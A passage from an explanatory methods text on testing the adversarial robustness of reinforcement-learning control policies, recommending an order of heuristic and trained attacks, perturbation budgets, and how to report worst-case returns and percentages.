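Heuristic attacks are still a good place to start because they take little compute. If one of them makes a policy perform badly, the policy isn't robust, and the tester can skip the longer search for a trained attacker. That search is needed only when the policy still performs well under the heuristics.

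The choice of heuristics strongly affects the result of a robustness test. In the tests by Li and colleagues, noise, the critic attack and the action-difference attack each removed less than 4 per cent of an undefended walker's return, while Robust Sarsa removed 77 per cent. A screening test without Robust Sarsa would have passed this undefended policy.

Robust Sarsa also ranked the five training methods in that study fairly well. Its ranking matched that of the stronger of the two trained attackers on Walker2d, and on HalfCheetah only two methods with similar scores swapped places. Undefended PPO came last on all four robots in both rankings. But on Hopper and Ant, SA-PPO came first under Robust Sarsa and only third under trained attackers. Heuristics are therefore more useful for ruling out weak policies than for choosing the strongest one.

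The evidence supports a test in this order:

1. Measure the natural return and the return under random noise. A sophisticated attack that does less damage than noise has probably failed.
2. Run several heuristics with different objectives. For robots, include Robust Sarsa with several value functions. For games, include MinBest and a critic attack, with multi-step searches against defended policies.
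3. If the policy still looks robust, train both SA-RL and PA-AD attackers against it from scratch. Try many settings and more than one learning algorithm, since Nakanishi and colleagues found a walker that withstood attackers trained with PPO but not those trained with SAC.
4. Test the strongest few attackers again on new episodes, and use those scores.
5. Where the policy chooses from a short list of actions, certify as many complete episodes as possible.

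A policy meant for use against outsiders could also face black-box attacks, but their results belong in a separate column.

A robustness test should include the standard perturbation budgets and several smaller and larger ones. The standard budgets make the results comparable with earlier work. An attacker trained at one budget may not be the best at another, so ideally each budget gets its own search. An option that takes less compute is to run a full search at the main budget, then retrain attackers at the other budgets using the best few settings from that search. The worst-case return can't rise with the budget, because an attacker can always use less than the limit. If the lowest measured return does rise, the attack at the larger budget was too weak.

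Robustness results should include the return under each attack, the number of attackers behind each score, the number of episodes, and whether the final score comes from new episodes. Testing several independently trained victims is more informative than running extra episodes on one. Li and colleagues call their defence's advantage statistically significant because its average was often more than one standard deviation above that of other methods. But these standard deviations measure variation between episodes of one selected robot per method, so they don't show whether another training run would give the same result.

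The main robustness score should be the lowest return rather than an average over attacks, because adding more weak attacks would raise every average without making any policy safer. Sun and colleagues also rank defences by their average return across five attacks, including random noise. The SA-PPO Ant policy averages 2,855, although its return under PA-AD is −1,296. On Walker2d, SA-PPO ranks above ATLA by average return but below it by lowest return.

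Percentage improvements can be misleading when the starting value is close to zero. Li and colleagues report that their defence improved returns under SA-RL by an average of 1,238 per cent over undefended PPO. Much of this comes from Hopper, where returns rose from 79 points to 1,728, an increase of more than 2,000 per cent. The defended robot still lost over half of its natural return.
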